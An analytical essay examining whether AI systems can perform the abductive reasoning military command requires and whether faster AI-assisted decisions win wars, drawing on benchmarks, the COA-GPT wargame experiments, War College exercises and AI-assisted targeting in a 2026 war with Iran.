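The models were much better at choosing explanations than at proposing them. On ART, a collection of everyday stories, they averaged 84.5 per cent when picking the more plausible explanation and 38.2 per cent when writing one. On e-CARE, a test of causal reasoning, they averaged 82.8 per cent for choosing and 47.5 per cent for writing. This fits Hunter and Bowen's suspicion that the fourth explanation is the hard part. However, a model is more likely to succeed by luck when choosing, and the grader could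 reject a sensible written explanation because it differed from the reference. On UNcommonsense, another test of open-ended explanation, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 78.7 per cent, which is far too high for a system that cannot propose explanations.

The task closest to military intelligence was naming the group behind a cyberattack. The models received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence per case over four to six turns and named a suspect after each turn. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs, the model named the same suspect every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, improved its accuracy from 40 to 44 per cent.

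A staff officer who clung to a first guess like this would be dangerous, especially against an enemy who had planted the early evidence. But the researchers ran each case only once, and they switched off the models' built-in reasoning or, where they couldn't, set it to a minimum. None of the eight models was among the strongest available when the study appeared in November 2026. The task also calls for recognising a known group, so it is a better test of whether a model can revise a guess than of whether it can invent a new idea.

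The study also includes evidence on speed. Jev, a fast decision system that picks an answer without writing out any reasoning, scored 86.7 per cent on ART's short multiple-choice questions, close to the best language models. On long detective stories, where it had to combine many clues, it scored 36 per cent, against 73.3 per cent for the leading model.

### More data and more computing power

The fourth step, that scale cannot improve abduction, is the easiest to check because researchers can compare large and small models. In the same study, the version of Qwen-3.5 with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, averaged 51.1 per cent when answering directly, while the version with 2 billion averaged 25.4 per cent. These averages include choosing as well as proposing, but they count against the claim.

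When models wrote out their reasoning first, they did better on problems that required linking several pieces of evidence, but often did worse on open-ended hypotheses. On one scientific task, GPT-5.6-Luna's score fell from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent.

Training can also improve abduction directly. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's set of hypotheses without reference answers, by whether the set fits the observations, extends to new cases and contains varied ideas. Training without human answers improved all three measures, and the gains carried over to established tests of abduction. But GEAR works only where a computer can run a hypothesis as a program, and few hypotheses about an enemy's intentions can be run that way.

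Hunter and Bowen's argument about data is stronger. Armies fight too few wars to supply many examples of command, so developers will be tempted to generate artificial ones. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* cites 2023 research in which generative models trained on their own output got worse when they lacked enough fresh real data. A simulated war can likewise teach a model only how the simulation's designers think an enemy behaves.

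### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics offers stronger evidence that a trained model can have new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture is a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard puzzles. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The site Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported that in December an Anthropic model settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem by building a counterexample.

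A finished proof is deductive, but deduction does not determine which construction a mathematician should try. The models had to find something that experts had missed. These results are evidence that learning by induction does not prevent a system from producing new ideas.

A defender of Hunter and Bowen can reply that in mathematics, answers can be checked and there is no enemy. A model can try thousands of constructions and discard the failures without harm, and a proof checker can confirm the one that works. In war, nobody can check in advance why the vehicles left the town, and a wrong guess may get people killed. An enemy can also change its behavior to mislead a commander, which has no equivalent in proving a theorem.

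The reply is good, but its claim is weaker than Hunter and Bowen's original one, that machine learning lacks the right kind of logic. On the weaker claim, models can invent but may not do so reliably when evidence is thin and hostile. Reliability is a matter of degree, and further progress could improve it.

### Does the argument cover today's models?

Hunter and Bowen submitted their article on 3 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and revised it the following year. They equate machine learning with narrow AI and write that general AI "only exists in science fiction". At the time, a typical military AI system did one job, such as finding vehicles in photographs.

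Today's language models are still products of machine learning, so they count as narrow on that definition. Hunter and Bowen's argument then covers them, and their results count against it. If "narrow" instead has its ordinary sense of handling a single task, the argument leaves these models out, since the same models answered medical, logical and cybersecurity questions in *AbductionBench*.

The *Military Strategy Magazine* essay gives a broader objection from the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop. He uses John Searle's Chinese Room argument, that a machine which manipulates symbols by rules never understands them, to conclude that AI will always make egregious mistakes and struggle to transfer knowledge between fields. The essay's author is agnostic about this, and a commander could be too, because what matters in the headquarters is how often the machine is wrong and whether anyone can catch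 its errors in time.

### Do human commanders meet the standard?

Human commanders often fail at abduction. The French generals of May 1940 and the American officials who misread the signals before Pearl Harbor stuck to their first explanation, much as the models did in the cyberattack cases. *AbductionBench* gives no human scores, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better. A fair test would give experienced staffs and current models the same incomplete and misleading reports, then compare how often they found the right explanation and how quickly they abandoned wrong ones.

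Barry and Wilcox agree with Hunter and Bowen that command needs a kind of judgment AI lacks, but they still want to build AI into headquarters. They propose combining language models with rule-based software that gives repeatable answers. This would make fuel calculations more dependable, but it would not explain the vehicles, a task they would leave to people. They also worry that officers who mostly edit a machine's plans will lose practice at forming their own, so the human advantage could shrink.

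Even if a machine explained evidence better than officers do, that would not settle who decides what to risk. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), which draws on interviews with British defence practitioners and legal experts, lists legal accountability among the main obstacles to AI in battlefield command. More accurate software would not remove that obstacle, because a court or a parliament will still want to know who ordered a failed attack.

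## Do faster decisions win battles and wars?

Faster command decisions, whether made by a person or a machine, can save at most the time a force spends deciding. In a hypothetical brigade with a 24-hour decision cycle, deciding takes 6 hours, and movement, supply and communication take the other 18. If AI makes deciding ten times faster, those 6 hours become 0.6 and the cycle takes 18.6 hours, a cut of 22.5 per cent. Even instant decisions would cut it by only 25 per cent.

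A cut of that size can still matter. Over ten days the brigade would complete almost 13 cycles instead of 10. If an enemy convoy will leave its position in 20 hours, the brigade would catch it with the new cycle but not with the old one. The saving makes little difference if the convoy is staying for a week.

Faster decisions shorten the cycle much more when deciding takes up most of it. Suppose a missile-defence crew needs 10 minutes from warning to interception and spends 8 of them deciding. Deciding ten times faster would cut the total to 2.8 minutes, giving the crew a chance to stop a missile that lands in 5. Deciding also takes up most of the cycle in some cyber operations, because an attack can cross a network almost instantly once launched. Planning a large campaign is also slow. Small Wars Journal describes a November 2025 exercise in which two groups of 16 officers spent three days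 developing courses of action for an operation in the Indo-Pacific.

The illustration also leaves out the volume of targets. A headquarters with better software may handle ten times as many targets at once without striking any one of them sooner. Much of the evidence from the 2026 Iran war concerns volume rather than the length of the cycle.

### What becomes scarce when prediction is cheap

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, use economics to explain why faster machines may make people more important, an argument whose steps they had set out in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). By prediction they mean using available data to fill in missing information, as when software labels a blurred shape as a tank. By judgment they mean deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, which is only part of what Clausewitz's readers mean by the word. Just as people buy more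 butter when bread gets cheaper, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect good data and clear judgment to become more valuable as machine learning makes prediction cheaper.

A commander can settle some judgments in advance, for example by ordering a defence system to fire at anything on a certain trajectory. The machine can then apply that one judgment thousands of times. When the right action depends on local politics or the state of a particular unit, each new prediction calls for another human decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work accordingly:

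| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong targets |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

If a machine becomes good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will respond by setting it a different one, corrupting its data or trying to divide the alliance behind it. In The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay forecast "more delays and confusion" rather than faster and more decisive operations.

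Their argument implies a smaller saving in the brigade illustration. If half of the 6 hours goes on judgments that no machine can speed up, the cycle falls only to 21.3 hours, a cut of about 11 per cent. Language models might speed up some of these judgments, because they can suggest aims and weigh options. A commander may check a draft faster than she could write one, but she may miss what it leaves out.

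James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, objects that automation neglects orientation. Goldfarb and Lindsay match orientation with prediction, which would make it the step that AI is now taking over. Like Boyd, Johnson includes culture and experience in orientation, so he thinks a machine that classifies data quickly does only a small part of it. He also borrows a warning from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, that the parts of a tightly coupled system react to each other so fast that people have little time to recover from a failure.

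Johnson goes too far in concluding that AI cannot reliably help people understand the strategic environment. A language model is trained on a great deal of history and doctrine, and a staff can use that. His point holds better for local knowledge, because the model cannot take into account that a battalion's morale collapsed this morning unless someone reports it.

### What speed can buy

Gallitelli has doubts about numbers, but he makes a strong case for AI planning. A staff under pressure usually compares two or three courses of action, while a language model can draft dozens, each with a different route or level of risk. The staff can also be smaller, which matters because large headquarters draw missile strikes, as Russian commanders have found in Ukraine. A small, mobile command post that plans quickly may survive where a big one would not.

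Faster machines can also give commanders more time for judgment. If the brigade's staff gets back 5.4 hours, it can use them to question the plan, rehearse it or sleep, rather than to attack sooner.

The US Army is pursuing faster planning with COA-GPT, an experimental program built on language models. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), soldiers tried it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The laboratory hopes to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds.

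For missile defence, Gallitelli would go beyond assistance and let the machine act within set limits while a person supervises and can veto it. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, recalls that in the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software realistically before the one war it was for, and that the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Programmers had corrected military software in the field in Vietnam, but a nuclear war would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too little time for such corrections.

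Parnas's objection is strongest for a system that must work perfectly the first time. It is weaker for defences against drones and short-range missiles. Crews may use these defences week after week, so programmers can fix mistakes between attacks.

### COA-GPT against a human expert

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested an early version of an AI planning tool in an adapted form of the computer game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A GPT-4 model received extracts from military doctrine, a description of the terrain and the position of every unit on both sides, and produced plans in seconds. In some tests it then received one or two rounds of scripted human advice, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed,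 and lost 10 for each friendly loss or retreat.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4 per cent less on average than a human expert, who played 15 games. The model's plans also lost more friendly units than the expert or older AI programs did. They think this may be because the model gave each unit a single order at the start, while the others kept adjusting during the battle.

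That is a good result for GPT-4, and newer models would probably do better. But StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs are close to a test of five plans. The enemy was also passive, holding fixed positions and flying a set patrol, and planning speed did not count toward the score. The experiment is evidence that a machine can produce a decent plan in seconds, but it did not test whether the faster planner wins.

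Gallitelli mainly objects that the score ignores friction. It gives every unit the same value, so losing a leader counts the same as losing anyone else. It may also rank a bloody frontal attack above an encirclement that avoids most of the fighting. He wants a successor that plans with partial information, estimates its confidence in each plan and revises orders during the battle. He also proposes live exercises in which both sides plan with AI. Varying each side's planning speed in these exercises would test the claim about speed directly.

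### Two exercises with a chatbot on the staff

People may also use a fast plan badly. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a Pacific wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

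In a crisis exercise on 1 July, student strategists planned an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the machine's first proposal. Neither the students nor the machine considered Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that machines cannot do abductive reasoning, but since both failed, the exercise cannot show that people are better at it.

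Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it comes from two classes and a model that is now old. But better models may not remove the problem raised by the Pacific game. Officers trust a model more when its plans are right more often, and they may then take longer to notice when a plan is wrong.

### The Iran war of 2026

Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, was a large wartime test of AI-assisted targeting. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Central Command also used Anthropic's Claude through Maven.

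American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, this was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Vision of Humanity, citing Central Command's figures, reports that the total had passed 13,000 by 9 April.

It is much harder to tell how many of these were the right targets. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, which makes Maven, declined to comment on the system's performance. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare notes that, according to The New York Times, American investigators found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor adds that the building had once been a military complex. These facts do not establish that Maven chose the school, but if the cause was an outdated record, faster processing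 would only have made the mistake happen sooner.

Having more targets also makes human review harder. If an officer needs 30 minutes to review each target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about 21 officers working for 24 hours straight. Staffs can review fixed sites such as airfields before a war starts, but not a missile launcher that moved an hour ago. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence institute, agreed that AI gave American forces an advantage in tempo but thought it had reduced human deliberation almost to nothing.

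The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American commanders later reported far fewer Iranian drone attacks. AI may also have protected American crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor. A shortage of aircraft or munitions, or a shrinking list of targets worth hitting, could explain the slower pace. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

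Iran had not accepted American terms by late November. Khamenei's son now leads the country. Donald Trump and JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats in the November midterms. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

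Goldfarb and Lindsay were half right about this war. They expected delay and confusion, but American forces struck very quickly. They also expected AI to make wars longer and less decisive, and this war has been both so far, though not necessarily because of AI. The war is strong evidence against the claim that the side with the shorter decision cycle wins. It doesn't show that speed was useless, because a slower campaign might have ended no better and lost more aircraft.

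### Can fast destruction produce a settlement?

In Clausewitz's account, a war of this kind succeeds when the enemy does what the attacker wants, which the enemy can refuse to do. Bombing increases the harm a government suffers by fighting on, but the government will weigh that harm against what it would lose by giving in. If it expects the terms to end its rule, it may endure a great deal. It may also hold out because it can still do painful damage cheaply, as Iran can in the strait. Killing leaders quickly can even make a settlement harder if nobody left has the authority to agree to one.

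The occupation of Iraq, Watts's example of friction between ends and means, shows a similar limit. American-led forces invaded on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April, and President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May. The means that destroyed Iraq's army quickly could not give the country a government Iraqis would accept, and taking Baghdad a week sooner would not have changed that.

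A fast victory sometimes settles the political question. A quick attack can finish before allies intervene or a population organises resistance. In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that ethnic Armenians governed, and the local authorities agreed to disarm within about a day. Azerbaijan wanted territory that it could occupy and hold, and the defenders had endured a blockade for months and had no outside army coming to help. Superior force probably did more for Azerbaijan than quick decisions did.

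Russia hoped for something similar in Ukraine in 2022 and did not get it. In their National Interest article, Goldfarb and Lindsay blame the insularity of Russia's leaders more than the quality of their data. Better logistics software would not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance.

Speed is most likely to settle a war when the attacker can seize what it wants and the loser has no other way to keep fighting. It is much less likely to do so when the attacker needs continuing cooperation, for example to keep a strait open, end a weapons programme or make a new government work. A fast campaign may then improve the attacker's bargaining position, but the attacker still has to offer terms that the other side prefers to further fighting.

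### Building a staff that can change its mind

In *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy, not simply deciding faster. He expects machines to sort data, flag anomalies and suggest explanations, while people interpret the results, weigh the risks and choose. In his example, software detects that armoured vehicles in a valley are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defences. They direct the software to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either explanation, and it updates its assessment as evidence arrives.

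This arrangement depends on knowing when to trust the machine. A person can check whether an object that software labelled a tank is one, but nobody can check a battle plan in advance. Pfaff points out that even the result is a poor guide, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern. Relying on officers' experience is also risky, since they may trust whatever agrees with their existing beliefs.

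Pfaff therefore proposes measuring how well the whole staff, people and machines together, fits its surroundings. He would assess whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand, whether it helps people form plausible hypotheses, and whether feedback improves their decisions over time. Armies would still have to find out whether staffs that do well on these measures also win more often. Applied to the Pacific wargame, the last measure would include the thirty minutes the team took to notice the resource problem, as well as the time Donovan took to write the plan.
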